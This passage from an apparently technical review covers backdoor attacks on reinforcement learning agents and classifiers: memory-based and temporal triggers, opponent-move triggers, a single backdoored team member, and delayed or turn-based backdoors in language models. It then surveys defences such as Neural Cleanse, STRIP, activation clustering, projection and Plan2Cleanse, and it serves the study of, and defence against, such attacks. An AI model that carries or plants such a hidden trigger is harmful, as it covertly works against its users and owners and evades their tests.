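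A policy that uses only the current observation can't respond to such triggers. Suppose the trigger is an opponent moving west, east, west, east, and the agent observes only the latest move. After the fourth move it observes "east", just as it did after the second, so it must choose its action in the same way both times. To tell the two situations apart, it needs a record of the past, mₜ, which it updates at every step:

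mₜ = u(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), with the next action drawn from π(a | oₜ, mₜ)

Here the record can be a single number from 0 to 4, counting how many moves of the sequence have matched. After west, east, west, the count is 3. Moving east next completes the trigger, while moving west resets the count to 1 because that move could start a new sequence.

Such a counter is a simple automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) explains that when behaviour depends on history, adding an automaton or similar variables to the state restores the Markov property. *Plan2Cleanse* does this by including in the state whether the trigger is active. The backdoored policy is then formally an ordinary function of the state, but a working agent still has to store the added information somewhere, such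 as in a stack of recent video frames, the internal memory of a recurrent network or the text in a language model's context.

The same record can determine how long the effect lasts. If the count stays at 4 once it gets there, the changed behaviour continues until the end of the episode. If a timer resets the count after L steps, the effect lasts L steps.

The number of possible triggers grows quickly with their length. In Surround, one of the Atari games used in *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), an opponent has five moves, so there are 5⁴ = 625 possible four-step sequences and 5⁸ = 390,625 eight-step ones. A given sequence can occur by accident more often than these counts suggest, because players don't choose their moves at random. Against a normal opponent, a backdoored Surround player stood still for four steps in a row at a rate of 0.7%, more than four times the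 1/625 expected from random moves. For eight steps, the rate was 0.09%, about 350 times 1/390,625. The attacker had trained this player to stand still when triggered, which may have raised both rates.

### A patch shown for one step

Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, were among the first to attack an agent's memory. Their agent starts at the bottom of a square grid with randomly placed holes and observes only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. The user wants it to reach the top right corner, but the attacker wants it to go to the top left after a coloured patch has appeared in its view for a single step.

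The agent's network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries a list of numbers called cells from one step to the next. Each cell changes according to

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

where gₜ is a new value computed from the current observation and the network's previous output. The forget gate fₜ and the input gate iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network also computes. Suppose the patch sets a cell to 1 and the input gate then stays at 0. With a forget gate of 0.99, the cell still holds 0.99²⁰ = 0.82 after 20 steps. With a forget gate of 0.9, it holds only 0.12. Training therefore has to find weights that keep at least one cell's forget gate close to 1.

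Yang and colleagues trained the agent in two environments. The normal one always rewards reaching the user's destination. The other shows the patch at a random step, and rewards reaching the user's destination before that step and the attacker's destination after it. Reaching the correct destination earns a reward of 1, falling into a hole or reaching the wrong destination earns −1, and all other steps earn 0. The patch disappears long before the agent receives its reward, so the agent can do well in both environments only if it remembers whether it saw the patch.

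Before each episode, the training program picks the environment with the patch with probability

0.5 + P_c − P_t

where P_c and P_t are the agent's current performance in the normal environment and in the one with the patch. If they are 0.9 and 0.6, the agent gets the patch environment 80% of the time, so it practises more on whichever task it is worse at. Training started on small, simple grids and moved on to harder ones.

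The table compares a backdoored agent with an honest one of the same design. Both trained on grids of 17 × 17 squares with 30 holes. The figures are success rates in per cent over 1,000 trials. When the patch is present, success means reaching the attacker's destination.

| Grid | Holes | Honest, no patch | Backdoored, no patch | Backdoored, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 54.9 |
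| 11 × 11 | 22 | 85.6 | 93.9 | 70.1 |
| 15 × 15 | 15 | 98.6 | 95.9 | 97.6 |
| 19 × 19 | 38 | 95.2 | 93.7 | 92.3 |
| 23 × 23 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 23 × 23 | 23 | 99.4 | 88.5 | 99.3 |
| 27 × 27 | 27 | 99.8 | 79.5 | 99.6 |

On grids near the training size, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time and lowered the agent's clean performance by only a few points. On the smallest grid with holes, it worked only about half the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that in such a small grid, the memory cells may not have reached a steady state by the time the patch appeared.

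To find out where the network stores its changed goal, Yang and colleagues ran both agents 350 times with the patch and 350 times without it, always showing the patch at step 12. Some cells reacted briefly, and others didn't react at all. Only the backdoored agent had cells that shifted at step 12 and stayed shifted for a long time. When they changed the values of these cells by hand, the agent switched destinations but still avoided the holes, which showed that the backdoor had changed its goal without harming its skill at walking.

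### Accidental activation in an agent with memory

On the empty 23 × 23 grid, the backdoored agent reached the user's destination in 0% of 1,000 trials. It went to the attacker's destination every time, although no patch had appeared. This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the empty grid is the same in every trial and the agent repeated one route. The agent went to the attacker's destination because the cells that store the goal drifted out of their normal range on their own at some point between steps 23 and 30.

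On that route, the agent had passed a long run of empty squares, which it had not encountered in training. The run as a whole worked as a trigger, although no single observation on the route was unusual. In another episode, the agent saw the patch and set off for the attacker's destination, but switched back at about step 20.

Accidental switching probably also explains part of the results on other large grids. Without the patch, the backdoored agent's success rate fell to 88.5% and then 79.5% as the grid grew, while the honest agent stayed above 99%. If many of those failures came from the agent going to the attacker's destination, accidental switching would also inflate the success rate with the patch, because an agent that switched by itself would count as having obeyed the trigger.

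An attacker could train on more varied grids or add a large penalty for going to the wrong destination without the patch. Yang and colleagues expect the penalty would also make the agent miss more real triggers. They think an attacker might accept this, because a backdoor that activates too readily is likely to be discovered.

### Constraints on consecutive readings

A change that lasts for the rest of the episode can also give the attack away. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore limits the effect to a number of steps the attacker chooses in advance. It also spreads the trigger over several readings, each of which can look normal.

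Their trigger is a set of conditions on the differences between consecutive readings d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₄. In their example, all three of these must hold:

- d₁ − d₂ < 0.01
- d₂ − d₃ > 0.4
- if d₃ − d₄ < −0.1, then d₄ − d₂ > −0.35; otherwise d₄ − d₁ < 0.1

(The formula in the paper has misprinted indices in the third condition. This version uses the constraints that the paper defines just after it.)

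For example, the readings 0.42, 0.47, 0.05 and 0.17 complete the trigger when the fourth one arrives. The first difference, 0.42 − 0.47 = −0.05, is below 0.01, and the second, 0.47 − 0.05 = 0.42, is above 0.4. In the third condition, 0.05 − 0.17 = −0.12 is below −0.1, so the "then" part must hold, and it does because 0.17 − 0.47 = −0.30 is above −0.35.

The same four numbers in reverse order are not a trigger, because 0.17 − 0.05 = 0.12 breaks the first condition. Adding 0.1 to all four readings in their original order leaves every difference unchanged, so the new sequence is also a trigger. Many different sequences can therefore meet the conditions.

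Yu and colleagues tested the attack on an agent that assigns 1,000 computing jobs to ten machines in a data centre. The agent observes each job's type and length and the waiting time at nine of the machines, and earns more reward when jobs finish quickly. Its network includes a two-layer LSTM. An attacker can activate the backdoor by submitting a suitable series of jobs as an ordinary customer.

During training, the attacker inserts trigger sequences and, for the L steps after each one, replaces the reward r, which lies between 0 and 1, with 1 − r. A good assignment that would have earned 0.9 then earns 0.1, so the agent learns to assign jobs badly for L steps after a trigger. The four triggers covered four to six readings, and their effects were meant to last three to seven steps.

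On average, the backdoored agents kept 97.8% of an honest agent's performance on clean data, and 97.5% of the triggers made performance worse. (Averaging the paper's detailed results gives the same two figures the other way round, a difference of no consequence.) Yu and colleagues also measured whether the effect lasted as long as intended:

1 − |intended duration − actual duration| / intended duration

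An attack that stops after six of its intended seven steps scores 1 − 1/7 = 86%. The average score across all tests was about 98%. The trigger with an if-then-else condition was the hardest to learn, and adding LSTM layers helped more than adding neurons.

These triggers are less ordinary than they appear. The readings are presumably job lengths, which in this experiment average 200 units with a standard deviation of 20. One trigger requires a jump of 90 to 100 units between consecutive jobs. The difference between two random lengths has a standard deviation of about 28, so such a jump occurs by chance in about one pair in 1,900 and is unlikely to activate the backdoor by accident. Jobs of 152 and 247 units would not look very strange separately, but someone who plotted the differences would see the jump.

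### An opponent's moves as the trigger

A customer who submits jobs directly controls part of what the agent observes, whereas other participants in a game or in traffic can affect an agent's observations only by acting. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) used an opponent's legal moves as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the victim's observations.

They trained the victim in three stages:

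1. Train a policy that loses quickly. The opponent's policy stays fixed, and the learner maximises the sum of γᵗ(c − Rₜ), where Rₜ is its normal reward and c is a negative constant. The minus sign makes good play costly, and c is a penalty for every step the game goes on.
2. Write a program that plays a normal winning policy until the opponent makes the trigger moves and then switches to the losing one. Record many games between this program and an opponent that sometimes makes those moves.
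3. Train an LSTM to copy the program's actions from the recorded observations, which is called imitation learning.

The program in the second stage could play the backdoored strategy by itself, but a user who read its code would find the switch. The recordings leave out the variable that indicates whether the trigger has occurred, so the LSTM has to infer this from the opponent's movements and remember it.

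The victim has to lose quickly because its memory fades, and doing nothing isn't always the fastest way to lose. In a race where two players face each other and each must reach the opposite side, a player that stands still gets in its opponent's way. In the version with human-shaped players, the trained losing policy took 54 steps on average to lose, compared with 110 for doing nothing. Across the four games, the trained policy took 12% to 51% fewer steps than doing nothing.

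The trigger was the opponent standing still. The table shows how often the victim won, in per cent.

| Game | Honest | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged players | 51.0 | 49.9 | 23.8 |
| Run to Goal, human-shaped players | 47.4 | 47.1 | 9.9 |
| You Shall Not Pass (one player blocks the other) | 49.5 | 49.9 | 17.0 |
| Sumo | 35.5 | 28.1 | 10.9 |

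The trigger lowered the win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points, but some of the lost wins became ties instead of defeats. In Run to Goal with human-shaped players, most matches ended in a tie, and the share of defeats fell from 52.2% to 20.8%. Wang and colleagues write that defeats rose by 4 to 33%, which is true only of the other three games. They also don't report how a player without the backdoor does against an opponent that stands still at the same moments, so the opponent's odd play may explain part of the change.

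Longer triggers generally worked better. In the four-legged race, the victim won 40.9% of games after five idle steps, 16.5% after 30 and 5.0% after 100. An attacker has to weigh this benefit against the disadvantage of standing idle and the risk that somebody notices.

Wang and colleagues' attacker controls the victim's entire training, whereas the attacker in *Fox in the Henhouse* only supplies an opponent for the victim to train against. This opponent usually plays to win, but occasionally it stands still for four steps and then watches what the victim does. If the victim responds with the attacker's chosen moves, the opponent loses on purpose until it has given away a set amount of reward. The victim's own training algorithm then reinforces those moves, although the attacker has not tampered with its observations, rewards or code.

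When the trigger was set to occur at a rate of 3%, the attack's success depended on the game and the network. The table gives the percentage of triggers that worked on victims trained with PPO. All the networks received the ten most recent frames, enough to contain the whole trigger, and the LSTM could also retain information from earlier frames.

| Game | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
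| Pong | 34.4 | 48.0 |
| Boxing | 35.0 | 91.3 |
| Surround | 67.3 | 83.2 |

Liu, Cullen and colleagues conclude that networks with better long-term memory are more vulnerable. The victim is rewarded for the triggered behaviour only later, when the opponent begins to lose, which would favour a network that can connect distant events. In Boxing, the LSTM's return fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when the opponent used 30% of its steps for triggers.

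The attack is easier to notice than the paper suggests. In Pong without triggers, an honest convolutional player had a return of 18.9, compared with 15.3 for a backdoored player at the 3% rate and 12.2 at 5%. The practice opponent also needs code around its network to track its reward and switch between policies, and a suspicious user could read that code.

In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), the trigger is the coordinated driving of several cars near the victim. Plotting each car's route by hand would take too long, so the attacker simulates and records cars with different driving styles. A formula specifies what the cars must do and in what order, and the attacker adds the recordings that satisfy it to the victim's training data. The attacker also adds "patch" recordings, which resemble the trigger but are not meant to activate the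 backdoor.

### One backdoored agent in a team

In a cooperative team, a backdoor in one agent can harm agents that have none. Early attacks on such teams put the backdoor in every member. Yu, Yan and Liu put it in only one in *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and Fang, Yan and colleagues extended the method in *BLAST* (2025). Both papers used battles from the computer game StarCraft, in which trained agents control one side.

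The trigger combines moves and positions. In the 2024 version, an enemy unit moves west, east, west and east while staying almost level with the backdoored agent. Its horizontal distance from the agent has to alternate between 8.8–9.0 and 6.1–6.3 units over five steps. A human player controlling that unit can do this within the rules of the game. The agents in these teams use recurrent networks because each one observes only part of the battlefield.

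The attacker starts with a trained team and retrains one member, leaving the others unchanged. The trigger appears in 2% or 5% of the training episodes, depending on the battle. For 20 or 40 steps after the trigger, the backdoored agent earns reward for bringing its teammates' observations closer to those recorded when the team did worst, and for changing its teammates' actions. To measure this change, the simulator runs the same moment twice, first with the agent's normal action and then with its new one, and counts the teammates whose next action differs.

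The table shows the team's win rate, in per cent, in some of Fang and colleagues' experiments. VDN, QMIX and MAPPO are algorithms for training teams.

| Team size | Algorithm | Honest team | One backdoored agent, no trigger | One backdoored agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | VDN | 97.4 | 95.5 | 0 |
| 5 | QMIX | 95.9 | 92.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | MAPPO | 97.9 | 90.8 | 16.7 |
| 8 | VDN | 95.6 | 93.7 | 3.1 |
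| 8 | MAPPO | 97.5 | 91.6 | 18.4 |

The defeats of the team of three are weak evidence that the backdoored agent misled its teammates, because a team that size loses a third of its strength if one member merely stops fighting. The team of eight provides better evidence. In recorded games, the backdoored agent left the fighting but stayed within sight of its teammates, and it was the last to die. Some teammates followed it into bad positions, and the team stopped concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time.

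### When trigger, behaviour and harm come apart

In a backdoor attack on an agent, the trigger can appear, the output can change and the error can be completed at different times, whereas with an image classifier all three happen together on a single image.

| Attack | Trigger | Changed behaviour | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a stop sign | One image | Same image | Wrong label for that image |
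| Patch on the grid | One step | From that step to the end | Arrival at the wrong corner |
| Series of computing jobs | 4–6 readings | Next 3–7 steps | Slow jobs until the queues clear |
| Enemy unit's moves in StarCraft | 4–5 steps | Next 20 or 40 steps | Teammates die and the team loses |

Harm can continue after the agent has returned to normal. In the job-scheduling experiment, the backdoored agent soon assigned jobs properly again. But when two attacks came close together, the second caused longer delays than the first because the queues from the first had not yet cleared. Fang and colleagues saw a similar effect in Pursuit, the game in which a team surrounds evaders. After the attack, most agents took a while to earn rewards again because the backdoored agent had drawn some of them into poor positions.

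Changed behaviour can also outlast the trigger in agents built on language models. Zhan and colleagues define their household robot's backdoor by the first step when the knife comes into view. From then on, the agent is supposed to follow the malicious plan, even if it no longer sees the knife. Its context includes the task history, so it can retain what has happened without an LSTM cell.

Agents without memory return to normal as soon as the trigger disappears, so an attacker may have to repeat it. *UBA-ORL* (2026) compares trigger schedules for a backdoor that grows stronger when the owner makes a trained agent "unlearn" part of its data. With one window of ten triggered steps, unlearning increased the damage by 23 percentage points on average. The increase was 33 points with a trigger at every twentieth step and 58 with one at every tenth. In a long episode, the repeated triggers total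 far more than ten steps, so their spacing may not explain the larger increases.

Yang and colleagues suggested that an agent could see the trigger, behave normally for a long time and change only when it reaches an important decision. This delay, which they compared to a virus's incubation period, would make it hard for the owner to work out what had caused the change. They also suggested a second trigger that switches the backdoor off, but they tested neither idea.

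Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a delayed backdoor on text classifiers in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*. They argue that nearly all earlier attacks and defences rest on an "immediacy assumption", that a backdoor acts as soon as its trigger appears. Their backdoor counts how often the trigger has occurred and does nothing until the count reaches a threshold. After that, it adds a bias towards the target label whenever the trigger appears. In their illustration, a financial chatbot gives sensible answers to the first 10,000 questions about a certain stock and then starts telling customers to buy it.

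On four standard text collections, clean accuracy stayed above 94%, and the attack succeeded about 99% of the time once the backdoor was active. But a classifier doesn't normally remember anything from one input to the next, so the attacker has to attach a small piece of program logic that keeps the count, and anyone who inspects the model's structure could find that logic. Ding and colleagues also say that a delay would allow everyday words as triggers, because a long dormant phase hides their effect from testers, but their experiments used rare words.

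Other attacks depend on time in different ways. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes an earlier language model that behaves differently depending on the year stated in its prompt, and another that secretly carries information between separate conversations and activates only after a certain series of them. In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026), the trigger is the position of a message in the conversation. If 𝒯 is the attacker's set of turns, the backdoor activates at turn t when

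g(t) = 1[t ∈ 𝒯]

equals 1, whatever the user has written. With 𝒯 = {6}, the first five answers are normal and the sixth is malicious. Neither the attacker nor the user has to do anything unusual, and a test made up of single questions would never reach the sixth turn. The attacker can also require a certain phrase at that turn, which makes the backdoor harder to find by accident.

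## Finding and removing backdoors, in classifiers and in agents

An owner who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know what its trigger is, so defences look for traces the backdoor may leave in the training data, the network's weights, the inputs that arrive during use or the model's behaviour. To recognise a trace, the defender has to assume something about the trigger. The first defences, from 2018 and 2019, assume it is a small pattern on a single image.

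### Searching for the smallest patch

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for the trigger itself. To make a clean network label every image "speed limit", someone would normally have to change a large part of each image. In a backdoored network with that target label, a small patch is enough. The defender doesn't know the target, so the search tries each label y in turn and looks for the mask m and pattern Δ that minimise

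Σ L(f(x′), y) + λ · |m|

Here x′ is a clean image stamped as in BadNets, except that the mask and pattern are unknown. The sum runs over a set of clean images, and the loss L is low when the stamped images get the label y. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. The algorithm adjusts λ so that the patch still produces the label y on more than 99% of the images.

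The search gives one patch size per label, and an unusually small patch suggests a backdoor. Wang and colleagues measure how unusual it is with an anomaly index:

|size − median size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD is the median distance between the sizes and their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Suppose the median patch for a digit classifier covers 70 pixels, the MAD is 8, and the patch for the digit 4 covers only 12 pixels. The index for 4 is 58/(1.4826 × 8) = 4.9. A label with a small patch and an index above 2 counts as infected.

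They tested the method on six backdoored networks. Four had been trained to respond to a white square covering about 1% of the image, and two came from Liu and colleagues' attack on published face-recognition networks. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. In a network that recognises 1,283 people, the method found the target label but also flagged 23 labels that were not infected. Checking every label of this network took 5.2 hours, which dropping unpromising labels early reduced to 1.3 hours.

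The recovered patch sometimes differed from the attacker's. For digits, it was in the same corner but covered 12 pixels instead of 16. In Liu and colleagues' networks, it appeared in a different part of the picture and was about 6 or 11 times smaller than the real trigger, so these networks also responded to patterns the attacker had never used.

The defender needs the network's weights and some clean images, but not the training data. The defense works only if the trigger is small and effective on almost any image, and if most labels are uninfected. WaNet's warping changes the whole image, and the input-aware attack makes a different pattern for every image, so neither leaves a single small patch to find.

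### Traces in the training data

A company that has trained its own network can examine the training images instead. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses the network's internal outputs, or activations, for this:

1. Pass all training images with a given label through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
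2. Compress each image's activations to a few numbers.
3. Split the images into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts each image with the nearest of k group centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing.

If the network recognises birds by their beaks and wings but labels a truck "bird" because of the patch stamped on it, the two kinds of image should fall into separate groups. The method assumes that the network relies on much the same features for all clean images with the same label.

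Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Mądry proposed in 2018, use the same activations. For each label, the defender finds the direction v in which the activations vary most and gives every image the score

((h(x) − average) · v)²

where h(x) is the image's list of activations. The defender then removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network.

This works if the poisoned images cause much of the variation in activations. Suppose they make up a fraction ε of the images with that label, and their average activation is a distance d from the clean average. They then add ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. For this to exceed an ordinary variance of σ², d must be greater than σ/√(ε(1 − ε)), which is 3.3σ when 10% of the images are poisoned and 63σ when 0.025% are.

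### Blending images and pruning neurons

STRIP, from 2019, checks each input while the model is in use. It blends the incoming image with a number of clean ones and looks at the predictions. A photograph of a bird blended with pictures of trucks, cats and ships should give varying and uncertain answers, but a strong trigger keeps producing the target label. STRIP measures the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy,

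H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. With ten classes, H is 3.3 if all are equally likely and 0 if the network is certain of one. A low average suggests a trigger. The defender needs only clean images and the model's output probabilities, but the trigger has to survive blending. A pattern made for one particular image would probably stop working once that image changes.

Fine-pruning, from 2018, builds on the finding that the BadNets traffic-sign network had neurons dedicated to the trigger. The defender passes clean images through the network, removes the neurons that respond least to them, and trains what remains on clean data. This assumes that the backdoor relies on neurons the main task hardly uses. When Wang and colleagues tried fine-pruning on a network for German traffic signs, the network's performance fell rapidly.

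In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues conclude that many classical defences work against reusable patches but struggle with input-specific triggers and with backdoors that attackers write directly into the weights. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that a trigger can look just like a natural feature, which would be a problem even for a perfect detector.

### A second test of the image defences

The 2025 review *SoK* found that more than 73% of the 183 defence papers it covered used MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are small collections of digits and photographs. Only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes. The review also tested 15 defences (16 according to the abstract) against five attacks, using three datasets and four network designs.

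The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The figures are percentages, averaged over attacks and network designs. Metasift filters the data before training, PDB works during training, and NAD repairs a finished network.

| Defence | Attack success, 0.5% poisoned | Attack success, 20% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 0.5% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 20% poisoned |
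|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 41.4 | 95.3 | 53.6 | 46.5 |
| NAD | 32.0 | 25.0 | 65.1 | 62.1 |
| PDB | 34.3 | 20.7 | 64.6 | 60.5 |
| Metasift | 8.3 | 68.3 | 12.6 | 9.1 |

Spectral signatures performed worst when the training set contained the most poisoned images, probably because the dataset has many classes. Each class has only 500 of the 50,000 training images, so if an attacker poisons 20% of the set, the target label has about 10,000 poisoned images and only 500 clean ones. The clean images are then the outliers, and the defence may remove them instead of the poisoned ones.

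No defence in the test was reliable on all three datasets. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift worked, reducing the attack success rate to 1% or less while keeping 66 to 80% clean accuracy. The other defences left the backdoor active, ruined the classifier or did not finish in time. But on CIFAR-100, Metasift reduced accuracy to about 13% even with unpoisoned data.

Neural Cleanse and two other detectors generally detected working BadNets backdoors but missed working backdoors from Narcissus, the clean-label attack. The test did not include STRIP or fine-pruning, the second and third most common baselines in the 183 papers. It also ran every defence with default settings, which probably made some look less effective than they are.

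### Image defences on a game-playing agent

Kiourti and colleagues tried activation clustering and Neural Cleanse as defenses on the Breakout agents they had backdoored with TrojDRL. They argued without an experiment that spectral signatures would not work, and they didn't test STRIP or fine-pruning.

They object to the retraining step in spectral signatures. A classifier's owner can delete the suspicious images and retrain on the rest, but an agent has to return to the environment to retrain, and the environment may supply new poisoned states. Ordinary supervised training is not an alternative, because nobody has a list of the correct actions.

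Activation clustering failed to isolate the triggered states. Only 0.025% of the training states had the patch, too few to form their own group, but the method did no better on a sample in which 10% had it. The agent apparently took the target action for two different reasons in clean play, so k-means split the clean states into two groups and put the triggered states in one of them. A Breakout player might, for example, hold the paddle still because it is already under the ball or because the ball is far away. With three groups, the triggered states did separate, but Kiourti and colleagues could tell only because they knew which states had the patch.

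Neural Cleanse can treat each of the game's four actions as a label. For the targeted attack, it recovered a patch close to the real trigger in the upper left corner. For the untargeted attack, which makes the agent act at random, it found a different patch for each action, and none matched the trigger. This was expected because an untargeted trigger does not lead to any single action.

In the TrojDRL paper's tests, Neural Cleanse found the patch in the one case it was designed for, and Kiourti and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could arguably claim to have detected the backdoor. The detection relied on a person looking at the recovered image. With only four actions, an outlier test would have just four patch sizes to compare. The paper's abstract still says existing defences are not effective for agents, and later papers often summarise the tests as a plain failure.

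Finding a patch is also easier than removing its effect. *BehaviorGuard* compares several defences on agents with TrojDRL backdoors. In Breakout, the patch trigger lowered the average return from 445 to 33. After treatment with Neural Cleanse, the agent scored 23 with the trigger and 253 without it. An adapted version of STRIP, another image defence, did far better, scoring 445 with the trigger and 477 without it. In cooperative teams, however, STRIP lowered the win rate without a trigger from 99% to 87% with one training algorithm and from 95% to 79% with another.

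### Removing what never varies

Bharti, Zhang and colleagues proposed a defence specifically for agents in 2022. It cleans each observation before the agent receives it:

1. Record observations in an environment without triggers.
2. Find the directions u₁, u₂, … in which these observations vary, ordered from most to least variation.
3. Keep the first d directions, which form the "safe subspace".
4. Replace each new observation s with its projection s′ = Σ uᵢ(uᵢ · s), where i runs from 1 to d.

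If a corner pixel is black in every clean frame, none of the kept directions involves that pixel. A white patch there becomes black again, and the agent never receives the trigger.

The defence guarantees that the agent performs nearly as well with triggers as without them, given enough clean observations. The proof assumes that the trigger lies entirely in the discarded directions. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024), which uses the same construction, also assumes that a good policy's ordinary states stay within fixed bounds in those directions.

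*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) tests the projection defence against two triggers in Breakout. The projection neutralised a white square in the corner but failed when the trigger was a missing tile in the wall. Because tiles also disappear in ordinary play, the projection kept the gap, and the agent played no better than without the defence.

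They call the missing tile in-distribution, but the rules of the game make this particular gap practically impossible, so it would not qualify under Ashcraft and Karra's stricter definition. A trigger that the game does produce should be at least as hard to remove, because the clean observations could contain it. The projection also treats each observation separately, so it can't remove a trigger sequence whose individual steps all look normal.

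Two papers disagree on how well the method handles simple patches. In tests for *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen and colleagues found the method to be the best of the defences on Breakout. It raised the score with the patch from 16.3 to 21.5, compared with 22.9 for the agent without a trigger. In the *BehaviorGuard* comparison, the method raised the return with the patch from 33 to 221 but cut the return without the patch from 445 to 212. It also took 1.29 hours to run 1,000 episodes, instead of 14 minutes.

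### Monitoring the agent's neurons

Vyas and colleagues reasoned that a trigger that looks ordinary on the screen may still cause unusual activity inside the network. They tested this on the lava grid, with a cross of lava as the trigger. They compared the activations of 256 neurons when the agent could see the goal and when it could see the cross, and found that many differed significantly.

Their detector doesn't need to know the trigger. They ran the agent through 10,000 clean episodes and recorded the range of 64 neurons' activations, cutting off the lowest and highest 2%, so about 4% of clean activations fall outside these limits. If many more fall outside in a new episode, the detector raises an alarm, and the owner can hand control to a person or a backup system.

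The best version detected 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly flagged 3% of those without one. Because triggers are rare, most alarms would be false. If one episode in 1,000 contains the cross, 100,000 episodes would produce 92 correct alarms and about 3,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 34 would be correct. Vyas and colleagues also chose the best result from nine detectors with 80 thresholds each, which a defender without examples of the trigger couldn't do in the same way.

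Another approach is to train a detector on known backdoored agents. In 2023, Acharya and colleagues measured how strongly each part of an observation affects an agent's estimates of its actions, and trained a classifier to recognise backdoored agents from these measurements. Vyas and colleagues report that this worked on lava-grid agents with in-distribution triggers in TrojAI, a US government research competition. The competition supplied 300 agents for training and testing, and few owners could produce that many themselves.

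### Playing against the agent until it fails

When the trigger is a series of moves by an opponent, the defender can search for those moves by playing. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, did this for agents with the BACKDOORL backdoor, which makes them lose on purpose. They trained a second agent whose aim is to make the suspect fail. It plays for N steps, then stands still for 50 steps while the defender adds up the suspect's rewards. The waiting period is necessary because a triggered player may take dozens of steps to fall or lose. The searching agent maximises

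−(R₀ + γR₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹R_N₋₁) + γᴺB

where Rₜ is the suspect's reward at step t. The bonus B is 1,000 if the suspect fails during the wait and −1,000 if it doesn't. For human-shaped players, failing means falling over. For four-legged players, it means a total reward far below that of the same agent facing an idle opponent.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 honest agents for each type of player and game. They repeated the search with 500 random seeds, which change the starting conditions. The search never found a trigger in an honest agent and found at least one in every backdoored agent. In the hardest case, however, only 11.6% of the searches succeeded. The paper recommends at least three seeds, but at that rate three independent searches would miss the backdoor 69% of the time, and 60 would miss it less than 0.1% of the time.

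The search often finds moves that differ from the attacker's but have the same effect. To remove the backdoor, the defender takes recorded games in which the agent failed, replaces the agent's actions with better ones, and retrains it on a mix of these corrected games and normal ones. This raised win rates by at least 3% more than the simple fine-tuning from the BACKDOORL paper. One full search took about six hours, and the removal took about two.

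### Searching by planning

Plan2Cleanse, the defence that Chen and colleagues published in 2026, looks for the same kind of trigger without training a second agent. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from programs that play board games. Each branch of the tree is a possible move by the opponent, and its value is the harm that follows:

Q(s, a) = −R + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the suspect's reward after the move a, and s′ is the resulting state. The maximum is over the moves tried so far from s′. The search sometimes tries a random new move and otherwise tries variations of the most harmful one. It then replays the best sequences to check that they reliably make the suspect fail.

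Chen and colleagues ran 500 searches in each setting, each with a different seed, and the table shows the percentage that found a trigger. In the simulated mobile-phone network, the backdoored agent is the controller, and the three rows differ in how readily it responds to its trigger.

| Setting | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, four-legged players | 58.6 | 59.5 | 94.6 |
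| Race, human-shaped players | 3.0 | 60.9 | 99.7 |
| Phone network, strong response | 1.3 | 94.9 | 93.6 |
| Phone network, moderate response | 2.0 | 48.4 | 90.6 |
| Phone network, weak response | 1.5 | 12.1 | 73.5 |

These percentages are per search, so they don't contradict the perfect classification in the PolicyCleanse paper, where one success among many searches was enough. In the four-legged race, random moves worked about as often as PolicyCleanse, which suggests that this backdoor is easy to trigger.

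Chen and colleagues acknowledge that planning can miss rare triggers. The search is efficient when part of the trigger already does some harm, because it can then build on that part. If the trigger has no effect until an eight-step sequence is complete, the search has little to guide it.

Plan2Cleanse also protects the agent during play. When an opponent's move resembles part of a known trigger, it simulates 500 continuations of four steps each and replaces the agent's action with the one that gives the best result. In the race between human-shaped agents, this raised the agent's win rate against an opponent using the trigger from 34.7% to 53.3%. An agent without a backdoor won 47.0%, so some of the gain probably comes from planning ahead rather than removing the backdoor. In the race between four-legged agents, the win rate was 31.3% with Plan2Cleanse and 40.3% with PolicyCleanse.

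The defender doesn't need the agent's weights or any clean data, but does need a simulator that can start from the current situation. The simulator also has to be fast, since a single replacement in the race takes 2,000 simulated steps. In the phone network, where 50 steps are enough, a replacement took 26 milliseconds.

### Reconstructing the trigger and retraining

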